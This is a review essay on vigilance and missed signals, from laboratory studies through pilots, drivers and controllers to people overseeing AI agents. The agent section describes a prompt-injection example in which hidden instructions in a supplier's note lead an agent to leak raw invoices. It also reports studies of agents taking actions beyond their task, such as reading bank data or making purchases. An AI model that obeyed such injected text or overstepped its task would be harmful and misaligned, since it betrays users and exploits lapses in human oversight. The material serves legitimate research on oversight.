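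Online experiments make samples this large practical. Claypoole and colleagues concluded from their laboratory replication that researchers could run some vigilance tasks online. But the replication matched the original only when they used corrected or nonparametric measures of signal detection, so researchers still need to choose the measure carefully, even with a large sample. It is also hard to keep volunteers watching an uneventful screen at home for hours. A single failure per person gives a miss rate for the group but can't identify which people are poor monitors.

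Researchers can study professionals at work by planting test signals among the real events, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with mammograms. The operators, equipment and consequences are real, and the researchers know when each test signal appeared. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance for studies in such settings.

Planting signals also raises their prevalence. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a signal and the researcher plants two more. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who considers all errors equally bad, this lowers the miss rate from 79% to 67%, so the study would understate the miss rate without planting. The planted signals also have to look like real ones, because if operators can tell them apart, the study measures only how well they detect planted signals.

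Hierarchical models make better use of small counts. They estimate how performance varies across the whole group and use that to interpret each person's results. Suppose the group's data suggest that people's true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a simple model of this kind, the estimate for someone who detects 4 signals out of 4 is about 84%, because a typical person could easily get that result by luck. For someone who detects 40 out of 40, it is about 95%. Adding 0.5 to each count doesn't use this information about the group.

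*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* used a hierarchical model for its 99 participants. In their later online study, McCarley and Yamani used one again and found no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. A cruder analysis might have produced a definite answer that the data didn't support. But a hierarchical model can't correct for how the experimenter collected the data. If people saw a signal every minute, the model gives a better estimate of their performance at that rate, but it doesn't show how they would perform with one every two weeks.

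## Do the laboratory findings hold in real work?

One objection to the laboratory research is that the vigilance decrement is a product of dull, artificial tasks. Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that people with real monitoring jobs seldom watch one thing for long. Casner and Schooler (2015) note in *Vigilance impossible* that pilots have to answer the radio and read checklists while they monitor, and that researchers who observed lifeguards and prison guards found that other duties kept interrupting the guards' scanning. If the decrement needs a long, unbroken watch, it may rarely have time to develop at work.

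But someone who keeps breaking off to do other things can miss a signal for that reason, even if no decrement develops.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner and Schooler tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a full-motion simulator, each served as the pilot monitoring on three flight segments of about 16 minutes. They had to make a standard callout for each assigned altitude. Airline training departments treat these callouts as a good indicator of how well a pilot monitors in general.

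The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made every callout. They did no worse on the last callout of a segment than on the first, but this is weak evidence against a decrement. On Teichner's average curve, detection falls by only about five percentage points in the first 15 minutes. With about 47 callouts at each position, the difference between first and last is uncertain by roughly 17 points either way, which is too imprecise to rule out a drop that small.

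Interruptions mattered more. Pilots made 11 of 26 callouts when they were talking or operating equipment at the moment the callout was due, and 93 of 113 when they were doing neither. But 20 of the 35 misses happened when nothing else was visibly occupying the pilot, a miss rate of 18%. At that rate, pilots who were never interrupted would still have missed about 25 callouts. Removing the interruptions would therefore have prevented less than a third of the misses.

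Daydreaming may explain some of the rest. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it had nothing to do with the flight. During approaches, which left gaps between altitude instructions, pilots tended to let their minds wander after making a callout. During arrivals, they had to start watching for the next altitude immediately, and off-task thoughts were associated with missed callouts. The pilots seem to have kept their daydreaming to safe moments where possible, but to have daydreamed even when there were none.

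This is good evidence that long experience does not prevent lapses in monitoring, even with an experimenter sitting behind the pilot. However, it is not a reliable guide to how often pilots miss an autopilot failure, because the callouts were for routine events that the pilots expected several times every 15 minutes. A pilot who failed to make a callout may also have seen the altitude and not spoken. The researchers had told the other pilot not to volunteer help, whereas on a real flight a colleague might have given a reminder.

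### What accident records can show

Airlines introduced the altitude callouts after Eastern Air Lines flight 401 crashed in 1972. The crew noticed that a light confirming the position of the landing gear had not come on, because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on the problem, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades without anyone noticing. Airlines then made one pilot formally responsible for monitoring, but Casner and Schooler point out that this did not end such accidents. None of the four pilots in the cockpit of the airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 noticed the falling airspeed on an instrument directly in front of them.

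The Eastern crew were absorbed in another fault, as some of Casner and Schooler's pilots were in the radio, rather than worn out by a long, uneventful watch. The accident supports the claim that people neglect automation when other work competes for their attention, but it provides little evidence about the effect of time on watch.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites a study by Mosier and colleagues of aviation incidents reported to NASA's database. Among incidents where they suspected that the crew had relied too much on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance. German aviators who answered an anonymous questionnaire about automation incidents also named failures of vigilance as the largest contributor to human error.

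The 77% figure partly reflects how the incidents were chosen. Relying too much on automation usually means not checking it, so a high share of vigilance failures is to be expected among cases of overreliance.

The figure also can't be turned into a miss rate, because a crew that catches an error promptly usually has nothing to report. Suppose crews face 10,000 autopilot errors, catch 9,900 of them, and report the other 100 as incidents. If 77 of those reports involve a failure of vigilance, crews missed fewer than 1% of the errors because of such failures. If crews had faced only 200 errors and filed the same 100 reports, the share would be 38.5%.

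Finding a lapse before an incident does not prove that the lapse caused it. The pilots Casner and Schooler studied had their minds on something else about a third of the time during simulated flights in which nothing went wrong. An investigator who looks for inattention will therefore find some in incidents that had other causes. To tell whether lapses contribute to incidents, researchers would need to know how often crews were inattentive on comparable flights without an incident.

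Endsley's classification of the 26 automation-related accidents and incidents on Gawron's list has the same limits but gives more detail about what went wrong. Besides the 58% of cases in which Endsley judged that operators were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, 27% involved confusion about what the automation was doing and 36% involved difficulty directing it. The categories overlap because some cases had several problems. In 61% of the cases, complex automation did not behave as people expected or as the situation required, and in 38% someone had accidentally selected the wrong mode or disconnected the system.

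A crew can lose track of an aircraft because the automation is hard to follow, so the 58% is not the share of accidents that a more attentive crew would have prevented. In the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, for example, the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent, and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display they were reading.

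### Driving experiments and the classic watch

Drivers are a harder test of the laboratory findings than pilots, because most have no training in supervising a machine and have far less time to react. In *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) examined whether driving studies had used the same kind of task as laboratory studies. They drew up 18 features of a classic vigilance task from the most-cited vigilance papers of each decade. For example, the observer is alone, the signals are rare, brief and unpredictable, and the task is long and monotonous. They then looked for these features in 39 driving tasks from published experiments on drivers' vigilance.

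On average, the driving tasks had 36% of the features and lacked 18%. The original papers did not give enough detail to judge the other 46%. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that driving experiments have little in common with the classic vigilance task, but this goes too far because the unreported features may well have been present. Among the features they could judge, about two-thirds were present (36 out of 54). For the artificial tasks that researchers had added to driving, such as responding to tones, the figure was about three-quarters (64 out of 87), which is not much higher.

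The missing details are a serious problem. For 31 of the 39 driving tasks, nobody had reported how often signals came, and in the other eight the rate ranged from about 5 to 1,560 an hour. More than two-thirds of the tasks took place in simulators, and only about half of those included any other traffic. When researchers specified a signal, about half the time it was a drift from a set lane position or speed. Partial automation now corrects such drifts, so these experiments are a poor guide to what is left for the driver.

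### Too much to do or too little?

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over, possibly without being warned, if the car fails to handle something. In 2018 the psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton reported that drivers in a simulator became steadily worse at detecting hazards that such a car would not have recognised. They also became slower to respond to those they did detect.

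In a follow-up experiment, 60 drivers, most of them around 20 years old, supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes as it drove itself at 60 miles an hour along a straight road in fog. Every two or four seconds it passed another car waiting at a junction. About 5% of the waiting cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one of these. Each waiting car was visible for a third of a second. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

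Drivers' detection of hazards fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then levelled off. From the first ten minutes to the last, it fell by 6% in the easiest condition, where cars came slowly and on predictable sides, and by 20% in the hardest. Drivers also detected fewer hazards overall when the cars came faster or on unpredictable sides. They rated the work as demanding, well above the midpoint of the NASA Task Load Index, and reported more distress afterwards than before.

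Greenlee and colleagues concluded that drivers of partly automated cars are overloaded. Drivers detected less overall when events came faster or on an unpredictable side. The researchers reasoned that having more to inspect should have helped if boredom were the problem. Resource theory also predicts that these demands make detection decline more steeply over time. They did not reliably find this, but thought their study might have been too small to show it.

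Greenlee and colleagues also relied on an apparent loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with A′, which can fall when only the criterion has moved. The criterion did become stricter here, since false alarms fell along with detections. Practice may have contributed to that change, because 10% of the waiting cars were dangerous during practice, about twice the share in the main drive. Greenlee and colleagues accepted that this could explain the change in criterion but not the loss of sensitivity. Given the problem with A′, the loss of sensitivity is doubtful too.

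McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 articles on partly automated driving and took the opposite view, that drivers have too little to do. People often report a lower workload and less engagement after a partly automated drive than after driving by hand. They also respond more slowly to emergencies. In one simulator study, when a parked van suddenly pulled out, drivers who had been supervising the automation took longer to react than those who had been driving. In another, people responded faster when the automation handled only part of the driving than when it controlled both steering and speed.

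Some results do not fit this pattern. A study of 30 people, with two emergencies per drive, found no difference between automated and manual driving, though McWilliams and Ward note that a difference is hard to detect with so few events. When drivers had to distinguish between two kinds of tone, their responses did not consistently slow during the drive, possibly because the extra task kept them alert.

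The two views conflict less than they seem to. Greenlee and colleagues compared drivers' workload with the midpoint of a scale and had no group that drove by hand, while the studies in the review compared workload with that of manual driving. Supervising an automated car could be tiring and still be less work than driving.

The tasks were also very different. In the follow-up experiment, a dangerous car appeared every 0.6 to 1.25 miles. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a more automated car on real roads, where the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. The simulated hazards were 120 to 400 times as frequent.

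McWilliams and Ward describe performance as an upside-down U that peaks at a moderate workload. Even the slow condition in the simulator required 15 judgments a minute, which may already have been past that peak. If so, adding more judgments would worsen performance, even if an empty highway leaves drivers with too little to do. Both sets of studies support the claim that drivers respond less well as a partly automated drive goes on. The simulator result probably applies more to a busy visual search than to a quiet highway, where underload is the more likely danger.

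A better test would use rare hazards on a quiet simulated highway and give some drivers extra driving-related work. If those drivers detected more hazards than the others, underload would be the better explanation.

### On the road

Only two of the 20 articles in McWilliams and Ward's review tested drivers on real roads. In one, 22 people drove on a highway for an hour and pressed a button whenever they felt a small device vibrate. They responded more slowly when the car was partly automated than when they drove it themselves, and they slowed further in the second half of the automated drive. Their hearts also beat more slowly, which usually goes with lower alertness. In the other, ten drivers spent less time looking at the road ahead when the automation was on.

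These studies show that drivers disengage in real traffic as well as in simulators. They don't show how often drivers miss a failure, because responding to a vibration is different from responding to a hazard, and researchers can't safely stage emergencies on a public highway. Both studies were also small, and one lasted only about 13 minutes.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what disengagement can lead to. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. The Board judged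 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The Board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The case fits the research on complacency better than the research on the vigilance decrement, because the operator was attending to a phone, not gradually getting worse at seeing pedestrians while watching the road. The people in the laboratory who neglected an automated gauge were also attending to something else, but it was part of their assigned work.

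Most of the simulator studies leave out this kind of failure. McWilliams and Ward excluded experiments in which drivers could choose to do something else, to isolate the effect of monitoring. They also note that drivers are more likely to use a phone when the car is partly automated. Experiments that take phones away, as Greenlee and colleagues' did, may therefore underestimate the miss rate of drivers who keep theirs within reach.

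### Air traffic controllers and cyber-defenders

Evidence from air traffic control mostly concerns what controllers lose when they stop controlling the traffic themselves. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites a study by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft while they passively watched recorded traffic. Willems and Truitt found that passive controllers were slower to answer questions about the traffic and remembered less of it as it became heavier. These results from professional controllers support the laboratory work on being out of the loop.

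In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of falling vigilance in the brain activity of ten professional air traffic controllers. The controllers worked through two 45-minute simulations based on real traffic at Munich airport, one of them almost fully automated. The researchers found much the same signs in the controllers as in students doing a simple reaction test, and could use them to classify the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. This similarity suggests that laboratory and realistic tasks affect the brain in related ways, but it does not show how many conflicts a controller would miss.

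Cyber-defence is a newer monitoring job that exists partly because automation is imperfect. Software flags network traffic that resembles a known attack, but attackers can escape detection by changing their code slightly. Designers therefore make the software flag a lot of traffic, and people have to find the real attacks among many false alarms. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) simulated this work with 24 volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area, who were not working analysts.

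The volunteers watched two columns of internet addresses, each with a port number. At each update, a new entry appeared at the top of each column and the others moved down. The volunteers had to press a key within three seconds if a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. The screen updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. Six people worked under each of the four combinations of update rate and match frequency, and each person kept watch for 40 minutes.

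On average, people detected about 80% of the signals in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. The percentages and signal rates make it possible to work out how many signals each group detected:

| Updates a minute | Share with a signal | Detected in first ten minutes | Detected in last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 16 | 5% | 29 of 48 (60%) | 21 of 48 (44%) |
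| 8 | 20% | 92 of 96 (96%) | 77 of 96 (80%) |
| 16 | 20% | 148 of 192 (77%) | 149 of 192 (78%) |

The average fall of 11 percentage points in detection rate gives each group equal weight, although one group saw eight times as many signals as another. Pooling all the signals gives a fall from 81% to 74%. The detection rate did not fall in the group that saw the most signals. In the slow group with rare signals, the fall was only three signals among six people.

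The differences between conditions agree better with the earlier laboratory work. People detected 89% of signals at the slow update rate and 66% at the fast one. They detected 83% when signals were common and 72% when they were rare, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. Some misses at the fast rate may have been late responses, because people had to compare long numbers within three seconds.

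Real analysts can often set their own pace, which should make the job easier, but Sawyer and colleagues expect real attacks to make up far less than 5% of what analysts inspect, which should make it harder. So the volunteers' miss rates are not a good estimate of analysts' miss rates, even though the task looks like the job.

### Reviews of vigilance at work

In *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026) reviewed research on vigilance at work and found only 12 experimental or observational studies, from the armed forces, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes across these fields, and expertise and working memory affected how well people did. But the studies relied heavily on laboratory simulations, so the review adds more evidence about realistic tasks than about ordinary shifts.

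The review reports very large effects of time, often above 0.7 on a measure called partial eta squared. A follow-up article, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, interprets such values as meaning that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. That is a misreading. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, the measure usually leaves out the stable differences between them. If the researchers compare two periods, it is

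η²ₚ = t²/(t² + n − 1)

where n is the number of people and t is the average change divided by its standard error. Suppose 20 people's detection rates fall by an average of two percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between their individual falls. Then t² is about 47 and η²ₚ is about 0.7, even though a two-point loss might hardly matter at work. In the cyber-defence experiment, the average fall was 11 points and the value was only 0.21. A high value shows that people declined consistently, which is different from declining a lot.

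Sharpe and colleagues argue that attention may have a biological limit that neither training nor motivation can remove. Their best occupational example is a lifeguarding experiment in which vigilance declined after only five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, working memory and the number of swimmers affected the decline but did not eliminate it. They also cite radiologists who read scans less accurately after night shifts and sailors who had more lapses when they slept badly. But lost sleep can impair someone from the first minute of a watch, so these results don't show that attention declines during it. Accidents are reportedly twice as severe in jobs that require high vigilance, but those jobs may be more dangerous to begin with.

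They acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and the procedures. An operator who knows when trouble is likely can watch closely then and relax at other times, as Casner and Schooler's pilots apparently tried to do. This strategy helps with predictable events but is less useful against an automation failure that can come at any moment.

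Some evidence comes from ordinary shifts. In *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen (2015) asked reactor operators at a nuclear plant to rate their alertness and recent workload every 20 minutes. The operators worked rotating eight-hour shifts, and Jensen accounted for the time of day because alertness varies with the body clock. Jensen found that keeping busy helps operators stay alert at night, which supports the underload explanation. But operators who feel alert do not necessarily detect more faults, and busy pilots missed more callouts.

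### Which findings have support from the field

The prevalence effect has some of the strongest support, because Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted test cases in radiologists' ordinary work. Observations of trained people also support the claim that interruptions and wandering thoughts lead to misses, though the best numbers come from a flight simulator. Accidents such as the one in Tempe show that complacency and being out of the loop occur outside the laboratory, and the work with air traffic controllers shows that they also affect professionals, but neither shows how often they occur.

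It is less certain that the vigilance decrement explains misses at work. The highway study found slower responses after half an hour, and experiments with lifeguards found a decline much sooner, but many jobs interrupt the watch before it becomes long. The evidence for the usual loss of about 10 percentage points, and for a criterion that becomes stricter during a watch, still comes from the laboratory. None of the studies from cockpits, roads or control rooms measured how often operators miss real automation failures that occur at their natural rate.

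## Do people who check the work of AI agents miss rare errors?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web. People usually check agents by reviewing the finished work or by approving single actions when the agent asks permission. Unlike a radar observer, who can miss a blip by looking away for ten seconds, these reviewers can look away and return to the same work. They can also pause when they are tired, so the vigilance decrement should affect them less.

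The prevalence effect and complacency apply more directly. Like the people who searched pictures of luggage, reviewers decide when to stop looking and have to give an answer every time, so they can miss errors by stopping too soon or by answering out of habit. People also have a reason to check an agent less when it has a good record, and nothing stops them from approving work they haven't read.

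### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code that visibly failed for the third. The code with a silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before handing in their work. The visibly failing code did not pass those tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

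Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61%. They fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The share fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they had gone beyond the required tests, but often only by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. These checks seldom exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero. People produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases. In five of them they didn't realise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but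 failed to fix it. If noticing a defect counts as detecting it, the miss rate drops to 55%.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator, with an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time probably went into making the repair.

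Smart glasses recorded where people looked. Overall, their eyes settled on fewer spots per minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they missed one (167). But for the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the number was slightly higher during the task they got right. So eye movements did not reliably show whether someone was checking well, and neither did heart or breathing measurements.

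A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to end the extra care, but they call the evidence preliminary because the second figure comes from six people. That figure's size is another reason for doubt, because if the extra care had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate among people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round.

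Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain some of this improvement.

The agent's first version was defective in four of every six tasks, far more often than a reliable agent's would be. Participants had good reason to expect defects, so the prevalence effect suggests that they would have missed a larger share of them if they had been rare. However, participants may also have missed more because the stakes were low. One said they would have checked more carefully if the tasks had been serious.

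People also miss errors when agents browse the web for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent on tasks that included working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. They could watch the agent, correct its plan and take over the browser, but 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question still ended with a wrong answer. In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

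In the third study, a new display listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

### Planted errors in AI ratings

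People can also check an AI system's judgments rather than its actions. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the raters that the system could be wrong, but had not told them about the planted errors.

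The analysis covers 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores. Raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so they missed 56% of the errors. They detected 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, which is low, even though the conditions were favourable. Errors were common, and the raters had already scored every video themselves, so they could compare the system's answer with their own. Someone reviewing an agent's work usually hasn't done the task first. But the quality of teaching is partly a matter of opinion, and the raters often disagreed with one another. A programming error should be easier to confirm once someone has found it.

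About 59% of the raters' objections in the experiment were correct, but that share would be much lower if errors were rare. If 100 of 10,000 scores were wrong, raters with the same hit and false-alarm rates would catch 44 errors and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 4% of their objections would be correct. People whose objections are nearly always mistaken would probably object less often, and so miss more errors. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 would do best at this error rate by accepting practically every score.

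### Permission prompts

A person who gets a permission prompt has to judge one action before the agent takes it, and sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to judge it well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor, and the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient.

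The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. A quarter of the volunteers used a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, and they approved 24%. The difference between this display and the log could be due to chance. Refusals of safe requests rose from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the linked display. People using the linked display were more willing to refuse, but they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). Many approvals of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt probably came from missing information rather than careless habit.

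*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of deciding on an agent's permissions. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a language model allowed the actions it classified as safe and sent the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

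| Who decides | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that went beyond the task | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This rate is partly explained by the fact that the people who most objected to an action could choose "never", and so were not asked about it. But even including the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action.

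Neither prevalence nor the number of prompts is enough to explain these results simply. People who saw fewer prompts, a larger share of which were excessive, approved more, when both differences should have made them more careful. Perhaps they felt protected by the rules or the model. The session was also too short for people to learn much about how common bad requests were. Some of the people who set rules were recruited later, without random assignment.

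An approval in this experiment does not necessarily mean that the person missed an error. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Those who approved the call may have noticed that it was outside the task and been happy for the agent to make it.

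### Habitual approval at work

Professional users describe habits much like those that research on complacency would predict. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so their attention depends on the risk. These self-reports may overstate how careful people are.

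Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This rate doesn't show how many harmful actions people let through. If only one request in 100 were harmful, a user could approve 93% of requests and still refuse every harmful one.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents misused files or had a flaw that would let them do so. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts did not show what the action would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

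Like aviation incident reports, these counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The 80 cases of automatic approval also include people who had turned the prompts off. They had no request to examine, so they did not overlook a problem in one, though turning the prompts off may still have been complacent.

### Does checking agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who check agents' work do miss rare errors. Agents produce more plans, actions and text than a person can follow, and they keep interrupting to ask for approval. People respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself and lose the skills they need to judge it, which extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies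 use human feedback to train models, so poor oversight could also affect later agents.

The first part of the argument has good support. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on passing tests and were confident about code that was wrong. Better programmers caught more defects, so losing programming skill would plausibly lead to more misses.

The evidence that using agents causes such a decline is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading skills, developers' own reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures how many agent errors the same people catch before and after months of reviewing. In the coding experiment, people with more experience using agents did no worse than others. This result is only weak evidence against the argument, since the study was small and experienced users may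 have been better programmers to begin with.

The closest thing to long-term evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review proposed changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents, made by 400 reviewers over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30% to 37% and requests for changes fell from 11% to 6%. Comments on the code fell from about 1.0 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.8 in their latest.

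Growing complacency could explain this pattern, but so could better code. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments points to less careful inspection, yet even a careful reviewer will write fewer comments after finding fewer faults. Approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects. This suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but it doesn't rule out an improvement in the agents.

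Approvals rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. This suggests that better agents don't explain the rise, since improvements to the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have approved more because they had learned to give agents clearer instructions. The study did not measure defects, so it can't show whether people missed more of them.

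No study up to late 2026 appears to have measured how often people catch an AI agent's errors when errors are realistically rare and the reviewing goes on for months. The experiments used error rates of about a quarter or more and usually lasted an hour or two at most, while the GitHub study lasted months but did not count errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that nearly all the research it draws on about human oversight is older than agents that work through long tasks by themselves.

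Such a study would be large but possible. If researchers planted a defect in 1% of the changes in a set the size of the GitHub data, reviewers would encounter about 114 planted defects. That would be enough to estimate the average miss rate to within about ten percentage points, but not to track closely how it changes over time. The projects would have to agree to the test, and the researchers would have to remove every planted defect before anyone used the code.

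## What reduces missed signals?

Most remedies address only one cause of missed signals, so an employer needs to know why people are missing them before choosing a remedy. For example, a rest break can help a tired observer, but not an operator who has stopped checking the automation because it always works.

### Rest, interruptions and feedback

Besides the half-hour break, Mackworth tried interrupting observers by telephone. Shalev reports that waiting for a call during a two-hour watch made people perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* adds that telling observers how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, while only urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The interruption may therefore have helped more than the message.

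Much shorter breaks can work too. In H. M. Jenkins's 1958 experiment, some observers had a 30-second break every five minutes. Compared with people who watched without a break, their detection fell much less and their responses slowed much less. However, someone else has to watch during the breaks, which take up about a tenth of the time.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared rest with a change of task. In their first experiment, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of a screen. After just under two minutes, some rested for about the same length of time, others kept going, and a third group watched for a letter instead. When they all returned to the ovals, sensitivity had risen slightly after rest (from 0.915 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect) but had fallen in the other two groups (from about 0.91 to 0.88). Responses had slowed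 by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 after continuous work. In a second experiment with 521 students, performance was again best after rest and worst after continuous work.

The study measured sensitivity with A′, which can change when only people's criterion for responding has changed, so the rest may have made people more willing to respond rather than better at detecting signals. The test also took less than five minutes, and a two-minute rest may help less after an hour on watch.

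Alejandro Lleras of the University of Illinois argues that brief diversions keep people focused by letting them drop the task's goal for a moment and then take it up again. Helton and Russell's letter task was a diversion that did not restore performance, but it was itself a demanding vigilance task, so an easier diversion might still help. What people look at during a break may not matter much. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which pictures of nature restored performance no more reliably than control conditions.

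Employers can also try to raise motivation or vary the work. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* (LeDrew, Safati and Smilek, 2026) cites several studies in which greater motivation reduced the decline. More varied material has sometimes made the decline less steep, but it also made overall performance worse.

Baggage screeners at European airports must stop screening after 20 minutes, then rest for ten minutes or do another job. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline in performance during an hour of simulated screening, with or without such breaks, although screeners who worked continuously reported more distress.

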